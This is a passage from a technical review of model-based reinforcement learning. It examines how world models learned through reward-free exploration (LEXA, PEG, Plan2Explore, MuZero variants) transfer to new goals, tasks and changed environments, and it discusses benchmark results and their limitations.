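DDL also learns a step-count distance but has no separate explorer. DIAYN learns a set of distinguishable skills, and GCSL imitates actions that previously led to a goal. Both used LEXA's explorer in this comparison, so weak exploration can't be the main reason for their low scores. Skew-Fit, which has no world model, practises on goals it has rarely seen.

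LEXA beats the older agents in every environment, but only if someone picks the right distance measure. Averaged over the four environments, LEXA succeeds 44% of the time with the step count and 45% with cosine similarity. Choosing the better measure for each environment raises the average to 59%. That choice requires some knowledge of the tasks, even though the agent trains without a reward.

Goals with several objects remained difficult. In RoboBins, LEXA with the step count was the only agent to make progress on all eight goals, and its advantage over cosine similarity came mainly from the three goals that involved both blocks. In the kitchen, it made progress on four of the six single-object tasks. It also solved some combined goals, in one case moving the kettle, the light switch and a cabinet. Its average success rate in the kitchen was 37.5%, so most attempts failed.

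The gap between 6% and 37.5% in the kitchen suggests that many of the failures with cosine similarity did not come from the world model. Both versions used the same kind of model and the same explorer. Their data differed somewhat, because each achiever collected half of its agent's episodes, but the obvious difference is the objective each achiever was trained on. Exploration also mattered, because when Mendonca and colleagues removed the separate explorer in RoboBins, the agent no longer discovered the more interesting tasks.

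### Images in place of rewards

Mendonca and colleagues also made goal images for seven of the control tasks that Sekar and colleagues used to test Plan2Explore. LEXA averaged 910 points out of 1,000 on these, compared with 686 for Plan2Explore. Nearly all of the difference comes from two tasks, walker stand (957 against 331) and reacher hard (937 against 66). On the other five, LEXA averaged 896 and Plan2Explore 881.

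The walker result is evidence that Plan2Explore's poor standing score came from its reward predictor or policy training rather than a lack of useful exploration. This evidence is limited because LEXA uses a newer version of Dreamer and ran with only one seed and early stopping on these tasks. Mendonca and colleagues warn against using the results for rigorous comparisons.

Each of the seven tasks involves standing, balancing, swinging up a pendulum, catching a ball or reaching a target, and a still image can show the desired result. The comparison leaves out walking, running, hopping and spinning, which were among Plan2Explore's 20 tasks.

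### What a goal image cannot express

A goal image can't specify how fast the robot should move, because a picture of a cheetah in mid-stride could come from a slow run or a fast one. It also can't specify that the robot should avoid a wet patch on the way, or that it may take ten extra steps to reduce the risk of spilling something.

A single image can't express every task that depends only on where the agent ends up. In the junction example, the agent earned reward under A for reaching either L or R, but a goal image can show only one of them. With ten states, there are ten goal images but 1,024 ways to choose which states earn a point. Rewards can also vary in size and depend on actions, so goal images cover only a small part of what a reward function can express.

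A goal image also specifies details the user may not care about. Someone who cares only about the kettle still has to show the robot arm somewhere, and the distance measure determines how much the arm's position matters.

These limits apply to the achiever, not necessarily to the world model. Someone could relabel LEXA's data with a reward for running and train a new policy in the same model, as Plan2Explore does. The goal-image benchmark doesn't test this.

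The benchmark doesn't test the world model alone either, because the achiever has already practised on many images from the same environment. When the user supplies a new goal image, the achiever uses its existing policy. LEXA no longer imagines future trajectories and uses the model only to turn camera images into latent states. Part of what transfers is therefore a policy that has learned to generalize across goals.

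One way to separate the two is to discard the policy, as Keller and colleagues do in their few-shot experiments. They keep the world model and the stored data but train a new policy, value network and reward predictor.

Another approach is to search for actions in the model, with no trained policy. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 plan toward goal images this way, using models learned from recorded data. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that such planning becomes unreliable when the goal is far away. They trained predictors on top of five frozen visual encoders and tested them on robot manipulation. With imagined trajectories of five steps, the models ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps ahead, while the task goals were 16 to 53 steps away.

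For distant goals, planning purely in imagination succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning with feedback from the environment raised this to 30%, and imagining all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. When an expert supplied nearby subgoals, the planner succeeded 76% of the time. These figures suggest that the achiever's practice and its value network, which can carry information back from distant goals, may account for much of LEXA's success. But they come from models that differ from LEXA's, so we can't infer from them how LEXA would do without its achiever.

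### Choosing goals that improve exploration

LEXA spends half of its real episodes trying to reach random images from its memory. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, found that LEXA performed better in their tests when it collected data only with the explorer and still trained an achiever in imagination. For this reason, *Dr. Strategy* (2024) included a version of LEXA without the achiever's episodes among its baselines.

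Hu and colleagues' own method, Planning Exploratory Goals (PEG), keeps the practice episodes but chooses their goals more carefully. In the first half of an episode, the achiever tries to reach a goal. In the second half, the explorer takes over from wherever the achiever ended up. PEG looks for the goal g that maximizes

E[ Vᴱ(s_T) ],

where s_T is the state at the end of the first half and Vᴱ is the explorer's estimate of the disagreement rewards that will follow.

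The formula uses the state the achiever is likely to reach, which may differ from the goal. If an inexperienced achiever responds to every goal in an unfamiliar room by walking back down a familiar corridor, those goals have little value for exploration, however novel the room is. Even an impossible goal, such as a position inside a wall, can be useful if the attempt takes the robot somewhere new.

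To choose a goal, PEG samples 2,000 candidates and uses the world model to simulate where the achiever would end up if given each one. It then samples again near the candidates with the highest exploration value, for five rounds in all. PEG therefore uses the world model to help decide what data to collect next, as well as to train policies.

Hu and colleagues tested PEG with ten seeds in each of four environments. In the hardest, a robot arm had to stack three blocks. PEG succeeded about 30% of the time, while the other methods stayed close to zero. All the methods learned to pick up a block and stack two, so PEG's advantage was in discovering the last step. In a maze for a four-legged robot, PEG had visited the farthest area about 68,000 times by halfway through training, compared with about 3,000 for the next-best method.

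Without the second half of the episode, PEG never reached the test goals in the maze. Choosing goals at random also made the results worse, even when the explorer still took over afterwards.

These experiments used numerical states instead of images, so they don't show that PEG would work as well from a camera. Numerical goals can also specify more than images can. For example, the maze robot's goal included joint velocities as well as positions, so in principle it could specify how fast the robot should be moving on arrival. However, the success test checked only whether the robot came within a metre of the right place.

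When PEG began to stack three blocks, it became slightly worse at the easier tasks. Hu and colleagues connect this to the fixed capacity of the policy network, which is used for every goal. They also doubt that exploration without knowledge of the tasks can cover very large goal spaces in a reasonable time.

### Goal-reaching agents since PEG

Some later work gives the agent more information about which goals matter. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) describes a version of PEG that also practises on goals supplied by the environment. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes a method that picks practice goals from demonstrations, taking the agent's current ability into account. Both approaches make exploration easier but are weaker tests of whether a model can help an agent reach goals nobody anticipated.

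*BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning without task rewards to train a humanoid robot's world model. A goal specifies the robot's position, heading and whole-body posture. This avoids the irrelevant background detail in a goal image, but the task is still to reach a particular configuration.

Exploration can also continue after the agent receives its goal. If a robot has to reach a fridge that is out of view, a model that predicts only one future may place the fridge where it usually stood in the training data. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that samples several possible futures. The planner favours actions that lead toward the goal, but adds a bonus for actions whose sampled outcomes vary widely, since these may lead to a hidden goal. The paper reports success rates up to 22% better than LeWorldModel's, a similar model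 that predicts a single future.

This bonus resembles Plan2Explore's disagreement reward, but it measures the variance among sampled futures. For a coin flip, Plan2Explore's disagreement fades, but this variance remains because either outcome is still possible. The bonus is useful for exploring a closed drawer, whose contents stay uncertain until the robot opens it, but it could also attract the robot to pure noise.

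## Fine-tuning after exploration: which parts carry over, and when the environment changes

Plan2Explore and LEXA each consist of several networks, and a score on a new task doesn't show which of them helped. To find out, researchers can copy some networks from an agent that has explored, start the others from random weights, and compare how quickly the resulting agents learn during fine-tuning. The same comparison isn't very informative in a zero-shot test, because an agent with one untrained network usually fails outright.

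### A benchmark with a short period of practice

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark gives an agent 2 million frames in an environment without task rewards, then a task and 100,000 frames to learn it. The benchmark has 12 tasks, four for each of three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a quadruped, and a robot arm called Jaco. The two walking robots have dense rewards, meaning nearly every movement changes the reward. Jaco's rewards are sparse, because the arm receives a reward only in a small region around its target.

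In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2023), Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues tested agents that learn these tasks from camera images. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent cannot relabel its exploration data as Plan2Explore does, so it has to discover the reward during the 100,000 frames of practice. The reference agent, DreamerV2, trained on each task with its reward for 2 million frames.

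| Agent | What it does before the 100,000 frames of practice | Average share of reference score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQv2, no world model | nothing | 17.66% |
| DreamerV2 | nothing | 28.16% |
| Disagreement, no world model | explores | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | explores | 76.59% |
| Plan2Explore, reusing only selected networks | explores | 83.07% |
| The same, with a new planner | explores | 88.86% |
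| Full method, with a different exploration reward | explores | 93.59% |

The 39.0% comes from the benchmark's original publication, which used a different reference agent. It would be about 38% if measured against DreamerV2, so the difference hardly affects the comparison.

Disagreement and Plan2Explore explore in much the same way, but Disagreement keeps only an encoder, a policy and a value network for fine-tuning, while Plan2Explore also keeps a world model. Exploration improved the score by about 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. Rajeswar and colleagues explain that everything a model-free agent learns while exploring depends on the exploration reward, which is removed once the agent is given a task. A world model also learns how the environment works, which stays the same.

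The full method closes 91% of the gap between the untrained DreamerV2 and the reference agent. It also needs less experience, because four tasks share each period of exploration. Learning all 12 tasks takes 7.2 million frames, 1.2 million of them with a reward, while the reference agents used 24 million.

Some of that 91% comes from the full method's planner, which the reference agent lacks, rather than from transfer. Without the planner, Plan2Explore with selected networks reaches 83% of the reference score and closes 76% of the gap. These figures better measure what exploration contributed.

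The full method does best on the walker, where it averages 102% of the reference score, compared with 91% on the quadruped and 87% on Jaco. It beats the reference agent at flipping the walker (938 to 778) and making the quadruped jump (822 to 753), but does worse at making the quadruped run (642 to 904).

### Which networks to keep

Rajeswar and colleagues always keep the world model and continue training it. Across all the exploration methods they tried, copying the world model helped more than copying any other part.

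They always discard the value network. During exploration, it learned to estimate how much novelty lies ahead. Suppose it gives an unexplored corner a value of 50 and the robot's upright starting position a value of 2. If the new task is to stand still, these estimates rank the two states backwards and are probably on the wrong scale. Since the policy learns by maximizing these values, the agent would first have to unlearn them. Agents that kept the old value network consistently did worse.

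Whether to keep the policy depends on the task. Keeping it helped the quadruped a great deal and the walker slightly, but hurt performance with the Jaco arm. While exploring, the quadruped learns to move its legs in ways that take it somewhere new, which is useful for walking, running or jumping. The arm's exploration policy tends to carry it far from its starting position, and usually away from the target, while an untrained policy moves randomly near the start and is more likely to reach the rewarded region.

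Rajeswar and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the size of Jaco's rewarded region without changing the maximum reward. The old policy hurt more as the region got smaller, which supports their rule of keeping the policy for dense rewards and discarding it for sparse ones. However, the rule requires knowing in advance whether the reward will be dense or sparse, and they tested it on the same 12 tasks they used for the final score.

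The choice of exploration reward mattered less than the Plan2Explore results might suggest. Several other methods also produced useful world models, and on Jaco even random actions were among the better choices. The full method uses Latent Bayesian Surprise, which rewards the agent when a new image greatly changes the model's estimate of its latent state. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the model's estimate after the image and its prediction before it.

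Like the curiosity reward, this reward doesn't fade when the outcome is a coin flip. Even with a perfect model, the agent gains ln 2 (about 0.69) units of surprise from each flip. But the benchmark's robots, like those in Plan2Explore's tests, move almost deterministically.

### Planning with the reused model

The policy gives an action immediately, but early in fine-tuning it has had little training on the task. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore added a planner, Dyna-MPC, that searches for a better action at every step in the real environment.

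The planner starts with a rough plan for the next five steps, with a mean and a standard deviation for each action. It samples 512 action sequences around this plan and adds some proposed by the policy. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence. The planner then estimates each sequence's return, V, from the predicted rewards over the five steps and the new value network's estimate of the return after that.

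Next, the planner keeps the 64 best sequences and averages them. Sequence i has the weight

ρᵢ = exp(τVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τVⱼ),

where τ is a setting that determines how strongly the planner favours the best sequences. At the paper's value of 0.5, a sequence with an estimated return of 10 gets 73% of the weight when averaged with one whose return is 8. If their first actions are 0.4 and 0, the new mean for that action is 0.29. The spread of the retained sequences gives the new standard deviation.

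The planner repeats this 12 times, carries out an action from the final plan, and starts its next search from the rest of that plan. It therefore simulates more than 6,000 sequences for each real action, which takes a lot of computation but no extra experience.

The search looks only five steps ahead, so without the value network it would ignore everything after that. The value network and policy learn separately in imagination, as in Dreamer. The agent therefore uses the same world model both to train its policy and to correct the policy's choices while acting. The planner improved the average score for all three robots.

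### What the agent learns during practice

The practice period lets the agent discover the reward and correct its world model. To separate these two effects, Rajeswar and colleagues gave some agents a reward predictor trained on labelled exploration data, which broke the benchmark's rules. This made little difference for the walker and quadruped, but it helped with Jaco. Learning a new reward is fairly easy when the agent sees it all the time, and much harder when the agent first has to find where it occurs.

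They also tried zero-shot planning with the labelled data. The planner generally performed poorly, though it did better than a DreamerV2 agent that had only the 100,000 frames. Practice improved the planner substantially.

This result looks worse than Plan2Explore's zero-shot score of 81%, but the two tests used the model differently. Sekar and colleagues trained a policy and a value network in imagination before acting, while the zero-shot planner had neither and planned only 15 steps ahead. Even after practice, this planner usually did worse than a trained policy, especially on the quadruped, so some of the low score is due to the planner.

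The model also had room for improvement. Rajeswar and colleagues compared its predictions before and after practice in situations that an expert agent encounters, keeping the decoder fixed so that the latent states would keep their meaning. The more practice changed the predictions on a task, the worse the original model tended to perform relative to the updated one (a correlation of −0.62). With 12 tasks, this is only moderate evidence, but it fits the coverage problem, since the agent had explored the environment without seeing enough of what experts at the task see.

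More exploration helped somewhat. Scores generally kept rising until about 4 million frames, twice the benchmark's limit, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

### Transferring MuZero's parts one by one

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about a different agent, a variant of MuZero, in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. During exploration, the agent's model predicted rewards, values and good moves based on an exploration reward instead of a game's score.

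That reward comes from random network distillation. A network f with fixed random weights turns each image o into a list of numbers, and a second network g learns to predict them. The reward is the squared prediction error, (g(o) − f(o))², rescaled. The error is small for familiar images and large for new ones, so the agent looks for new ones.

The result is a hybrid of a decision-focused model and a reward-free one. It learns without a task reward, but rewards, values and good moves still shape its latent states. Training also shapes these states by making the model predict its own later latent features and making its encoder help predict the random features of the whole image. The encoder may therefore retain details that a MuZero agent trained on a game's score would discard, so success with this agent doesn't show that an ordinary MuZero model would transfer equally well.

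Walker and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a game with 22 achievements that is much like Craftax Classic. The agent explored for 150 million steps, then trained with the game's reward for 1 million. For comparison, they built a model-free agent with the same encoder and similar output networks, and used it for exploration, fine-tuning, both or neither.

| Exploration | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
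|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero variant | MuZero variant | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero variant | model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| model-free | MuZero variant | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| model-free | model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| none | MuZero variant | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| none | DreamerV3 | 14.5 | 11.7 |

The score and the reward measure different things. If sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, then the score is

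exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

With only two achievements, an agent that always unlocks one and never the other would score about 9, while an agent that unlocks each half the time would score 50. The formula favours a wide range of achievements, including rare ones. The score also includes every episode in the million steps, so an agent that starts out competent scores higher than one that becomes competent at the end.

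Exploration nearly quadrupled the MuZero variant's score and raised its final reward by about half, so much of the benefit was a better start and more of the difficult achievements, especially those involving stone. DreamerV3, which had no exploration phase, scored 14.5 after the same million steps with reward. The MuZero variant scored 16.4 with exploration. That difference is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure, so choosing a better learning algorithm helped almost as much as 150 million steps of exploration.

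The table alone can't show that the dynamics model was responsible, because the MuZero variant also explored more effectively than the model-free agent, which gave its other networks better experience to learn from. To isolate the effect of each part, Walker and colleagues started with an agent that kept everything, then reset progressively more of its networks.

Resetting the networks that predict rewards, values and moves from imagined states lowered performance slightly. Resetting the dynamics model as well lowered it further, and also resetting the policy that suggests moves at the start of the search lowered it again. Keeping the old reward and value predictors for the current state made no apparent difference, which agrees with Rajeswar and colleagues' finding on value networks.

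The policy matters in MuZero because it guides the search towards promising moves, and the agent simulates only 50 moves before acting. Walker and colleagues conclude that methods that transfer only the world model, such as Plan2Explore, could gain by transferring the policy too. The Jaco results show that this won't always work. Walker and colleagues also reset the dynamics model before the policy, so they never tested an agent that kept the model but not the policy. Their experiment therefore shows that the model adds something to a transferred policy, but not how much it would contribute alone.

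### Transferring only the encoder and the dynamics

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using real robot arms. Its agent, MPAIL2, learns a task from recordings of a human operating the robot. It receives the observations but not the operator's actions. The agent learns its own reward function, which is high for changes like those in the recordings and low for changes like those in its own attempts.

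MPAIL2's encoder and dynamics model learn only to predict the next several latent states from the robot's actions, so the learned reward doesn't influence them. This objective alone would allow the useless constant encoder described earlier, but training avoided this in the real-robot runs that Han and colleagues examined. One reason is that training treats the encoded future observation as a fixed target, so the encoder can't reduce the error simply by moving the target closer. Still, the latent states used only about a dozen of their 512 dimensions.

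When rewards and values also trained the encoder, its latent states collapsed in four of five runs. While they were collapsed, the reward network could not distinguish the recordings from the robot's own attempts, and the agent succeeded less than half as often overall. This shows a practical advantage of keeping reward training out of the encoder when the reward is still changing. MPAIL2's reward keeps changing as the agent learns, so the result isn't a general argument against training encoders on rewards.

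For the transfer test, a robot that had learned to push a block one way received recordings of the opposite push. Another had to pick up an object and place it on the other side. Han and colleagues gave these success rates, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| New task | All weights transferred, best version | From scratch, best version | All weights transferred, final version | From scratch, final version |
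|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the opposite direction | 90 | 88 | 64 | 80 |
| Place on the opposite side | 94 | 53 | 47 | 43 |

With transferred weights, the robot reached its best pushing performance in 20 minutes rather than 50. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues transferred only the encoder and dynamics model, and started the reward, value and policy networks from random weights. The robot learned about as well as with all the old weights. Here, the reusable part seems to be the knowledge of how actions change the scene.

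The best scores make the advantage look more secure than it is. Han and colleagues selected the best version of each agent after measuring its success, which a robot working alone could not do. By the end of training, the transferred agent was worse at pushing than the one trained from scratch and about equal at placing. Transfer clearly helped the agent learn quickly, but it didn't stop it from getting worse later.

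A version without a planner did much worse with transferred weights on the pushing task, reaching 14% compared with 53% from scratch. It had to rely on a policy that had already learned to push the wrong way. Han and colleagues suggest that MPAIL2 avoids this because its planner can override the old policy when other actions score better under the new reward.

All of MPAIL2's experience before these tests came from attempting the first task, not from exploring without a goal. The first task also involved the same robot and similar movements. The tests are therefore good evidence that a dynamics model can be separated from its first task, but poor evidence about tasks that require unfamiliar movements.

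### When the environment changes

In most of these experiments, the task changes but the environment stays the same. Rajeswar and colleagues call this the benchmark's main limitation because it favours agents that have learned how the environment works.

They therefore tested the walker and quadruped in altered environments. Each agent explored with a normal robot, then had 100,000 frames to learn to walk with a modified one. The leg lengths varied, actions took effect late, and random noise disturbed the actions. At the hardest level, an action took effect after nine steps and its reward arrived after 40.

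Agents pre-trained through exploration still did better than agents trained from scratch for 100,000 frames. On the quadruped at the easy and medium levels, the pre-trained agent beat one trained from scratch on the modified robot for 1 million frames. It also did much better than an agent whose early data came from random movements, except at the hardest level, where Rajeswar and colleagues claim no such advantage. The agent kept training its world model during practice, so these results show that a slightly wrong model is a useful starting point, not that the original model remained accurate.

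Walker and colleagues found less benefit when the objects changed. In RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm explored a desk and then received nine tasks involving the same objects. Exploration made learning faster, particularly on harder tasks such as lifting a ball, but an agent trained from scratch eventually did just as well. How often the robot completed a task by chance while exploring did not predict how much exploration later helped with that task, so the benefit probably didn't come from accidental practice.

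In Meta-World, another set of robot-arm tasks, the arm stayed the same but the later tasks included new objects. The pre-trained agent had a small lead until about 20 million frames, when the agent trained from scratch caught up. Model-free exploration made later learning worse. Walker and colleagues suspect that learning how the arm moves was not enough when the agent had learned nothing about the objects.

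These findings don't necessarily conflict with the tests on modified legs. A quadruped with longer shins still moves in mostly familiar ways, while an unfamiliar object can introduce behaviour that the model has never had to predict. The length of training also differs enormously. Meta-World agents fine-tuned for about 85 million frames, and the lead lasted for 200 times as many frames as the other benchmark allowed for all of its practice. A small early lead might matter much more for an agent that can practise only briefly than for one that can train for tens of millions of frames.

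One way to prepare for a changed environment is to explore many versions of it. Walker and colleagues suggest that this is partly why transfer worked better in Crafter, which generates a new map for every episode, than in RoboDesk. Rigter and colleagues' reward-free method, WAKER, collects more data in the versions where it estimates that the world model makes larger errors. Under the kind of bound described earlier, reducing the largest error improves the guarantee for the worst version. But the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of change that never appear in the training environments.

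### Keeping the reward and relearning the dynamics

When a robot is damaged, its goal stays the same but its actions have different effects, which is the opposite of the usual transfer problem. If its world model represents reward and dynamics separately, the robot should be able to keep the reward predictor and relearn only the dynamics.

Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried this in simulation in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*. They first trained DreamerV3 agents with the task reward for 20 million steps, while varying conditions such as gravity and friction. They then locked a rover's front wheel, disabled three of a spacecraft's 12 thrusters, or bent a robot's screwdriver by 15 degrees, and gave the agent an hour to adapt without any more rewards. "Reward-free" in the title refers only to this second stage.

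During that hour, the encoder, decoder and reward predictor stayed fixed. The agent updated its dynamics model from what it observed and retrained its policy in imagination, using rewards from the old reward predictor. This works only because the new dynamics model predicts the kind of latent states that the reward predictor was trained to score.

The original policies failed badly after the damage. The adapting agents recovered quickly at first, but their performance then became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and screwdriver. Agents that could see the true reward did better on all three tasks and came close to agents retrained from scratch, so the tasks could still be done despite the damage.

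Orsula and colleagues think that the latent states gradually moved away from those the reward predictor was trained on. This is plausible in DreamerV3 because the reward predictor receives the current recurrent state, a summary of past observations and actions, and the network that produces this summary is one of the parts being updated. For example, if one number in the summary originally indicates the rover's speed and an update makes it depend partly on wheel drag, the frozen reward predictor still scores it as speed. The agent may then learn to produce rewarded values of that number without the motion they used to indicate.

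The mathematical description of the task separates reward from dynamics, but a neural network can still entangle them. When either one changes, a model can provide a useful first correction, but its parts may need further training together to stay compatible. These results come from three simulated tasks with three runs each, and the drift explanation was not tested.

### The announced switch

Nearly all the evidence for reusing reward-free models comes from two-stage experiments, in which the agent explores first and the experimenters then announce a task with a fixed reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* criticizes this design because an agent that learns throughout its life may get no such announcement. A household robot might learn about cupboards while doing other work and need that knowledge only months later, because someone has moved the plates.

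The announcement gives the agent its goal and also triggers changes in training. In Rajeswar and colleagues' method, it determines when to discard the value network, whether to keep the policy, and when to start a new store of experience. Walker and colleagues remove the exploration reward at the switch and, in Crafter, also reduce the learning rate tenfold. Without an announcement, the agent would have to detect the change itself and decide which of its knowledge was still valid.

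The agent would also have to retain what it had learned. In a two-stage experiment, the task usually follows immediately after exploration, so the model has little time to forget. An agent that keeps learning has to preserve knowledge that earns no reward now, while using its limited memory and network capacity for tasks that earn reward.

A stronger test would let an agent pursue some rewards while learning about parts of the environment that don't yet affect those rewards. Later, without warning, those parts would start to matter for reward. The test would also need an otherwise identical agent without that earlier experience, since rapid improvement could simply mean that the agent learns quickly. Psychologists made this kind of comparison with rats. Once food appeared in a maze, rats that had explored it without food soon did almost as well as rats rewarded from the start.

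*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* identifies Continual-Dreamer as a step in this direction. The agent combines exploration rewards like Plan2Explore's with task rewards over a series of tasks. But its experience still comes in separate episodes, and its tests don't show whether something it learned before it was rewarded helped with a later task.

The criticism matters less for a robot whose user tells it when the goal has changed, since being told is part of normal use and a few minutes of practice may be acceptable. It matters more for an agent that has to notice changes in its circumstances or needs by itself, because the two-stage experiments don't test that ability.

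## MuZero: a model trained for one reward, tested on others

The agents in the last few sections learned about their environments mostly by exploring, so their training did little to favour one task over another. Everything MuZero's model learns to predict, by contrast, depends on the reward of the game it is trained on. MuZero should therefore show most clearly what a model loses by training on one reward. But the evidence is not very direct, because the experiments with MuZero usually change several things at once.

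### How MuZero trains its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three networks. The representation network encodes recent observations as a latent state. The dynamics network predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. The prediction network estimates the value of a latent state and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability.

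For training, MuZero picks a moment t in its stored experience and encodes the observations up to that moment. It then gives the dynamics network the actions that the agent really took next, one at a time, for K steps (five in the original experiments). The model sees none of the later observations. At each step k it predicts a reward rᵏ, a value vᵏ and a policy pᵏ, and training minimizes

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

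Each ℓ measures the error between a target and a prediction. The target u is the reward the agent received. In Atari games, z is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of the value after that. In board games, z is the final result. The target π comes from MuZero's search, described below. The last term keeps the network weights θ small. All three networks train together, so a wrong reward prediction at step five also changes the encoder.

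This loss has no term for the next observation or the next latent state. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* that the latent state predicted after k steps doesn't have to match the one the encoder would produce from the real observation k steps later. In the junction example, a MuZero agent trained on reward A could merge the two end states or swap them without penalty. Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately allowed this because it greatly reduces how much the model has to store.

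### How the search uses the model

Before every move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures inside the model. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and works down the tree. At each latent state s, it follows the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average return of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P, the policy prior, is the probability that the policy network gives the action. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions. The factor c is about 1.25 in small searches. The second term therefore favours actions with a high policy prior, but less and less as the search tries them.

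When a simulation reaches an action the search has not yet tried in that state, the dynamics network predicts a reward and a new latent state. The prediction network estimates the new state's value, and MuZero uses these predictions to update Q for every action along the path. After 50 simulations in Atari games or 800 in board games, MuZero chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. These visit counts also supply the training target π, so the policy network gradually learns to imitate the search.

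MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so these results don't show whether a model trained on one task can be reused for another.

MuZero's scores should be used cautiously to judge its learned model, because an agent can score highly with a model that contributes little when it acts. In Atari, MuZero played well with only one simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and additional search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. In Go, the model was good enough to support ten-second searches, even though training used searches of about a tenth of a second.

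If the reward changes, MuZero's reward predictor, value estimates and policy are out of date. Retraining them on relabelled experience could fix this, but only if the latent states contain what the new reward depends on and the dynamics network predicts it correctly.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, came closest to measuring how much MuZero's training target matters for transfer. They kept MuZero's usual loss and added self-supervised losses, whose targets come from the observations instead of the reward. One version of the agent was trained to reconstruct images, a contrastive version to pick out the features of the correct future image from those of other images, and a self-predictive version to predict the features of the future image directly.

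The first test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen. The new levels had different layouts and graphics but essentially the same reward. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, ordinary MuZero averaged 0.50. Adding reconstruction raised this to 0.57, the contrastive loss to 0.63 and the self-predictive loss to 0.64.

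Anand and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because the argument for value equivalence is that a model can ignore whatever doesn't matter for the task. They suggest that reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach the model even what does matter. To see what ordinary MuZero's latent states contained, they trained a separate decoder on them without letting it influence the agent. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoded predictions no longer showed the character's exact position within five steps, whereas predictions from the model trained with the reconstruction loss still did.

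However, better pictures did not always improve play. Reconstruction left the Chaser score at 0.24, while the contrastive loss raised it to 0.89. In the game Dodgeball, the contrastive loss lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.29. The averages come from only three to five runs per agent.

The other benchmark was Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks that Walker and colleagues also used. Here the reward does change. The agents trained on either 10 tasks (ML-10) or 45 tasks (ML-45) for 50 million frames, then attempted new tasks, first with no further training and then after fine-tuning for 10 million frames. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

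| Agent | ML-10, training tasks | ML-10, new tasks | ML-10, fine-tuned | ML-45, training tasks | ML-45, new tasks | ML-45, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| with reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |
| with contrastive loss | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| with self-predictive loss | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |
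| Q-learning, no planning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |

Reconstruction made almost no difference to success on new tasks before fine-tuning. The other two losses, which had helped most in Procgen, reduced it. They also reduced success on the training tasks, so agents trained with them may have learned less overall, rather than learning something that transferred badly.

"Zero-shot" has an unusual meaning in this test, because Anand and colleagues left all the networks unchanged rather than fitting a new reward predictor as Sekar and colleagues did. The agent had to work out the task while acting, from its last 15 images and its recent rewards. It could therefore score poorly even if its latent states contained everything a new reward predictor would have needed.

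### Higher final success without lower regret

The fine-tuned scores are a better test of reuse, and reconstruction seems to improve them. It raised final success from 94.1% to 97.5% on ML-10 and from 76.7% to 81.7% on ML-45. Yet Anand and colleagues conclude that self-supervision did not improve fine-tuning, based on cumulative regret, which adds up the agent's failures over the whole fine-tuning period. The success rates in the table come from the last million frames.

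An invented example shows how the two measures can rank two agents differently. The first agent succeeds 40% of the time during the first 5 million frames and 77% during the next 5 million, so its regret is 5 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.23 = 4.15. The second succeeds 30% of the time and then 82%. Its final success rate is higher, but so is its regret, at 5 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.18 = 4.40. Reconstruction could similarly make the eventual policy slightly better without making the agent adapt faster.

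Chance could also explain the gap of three to five points, because there were so few runs. The ML-10 figures for MuZero with and without reconstruction come from two runs each, and the ML-45 figures are medians of three.

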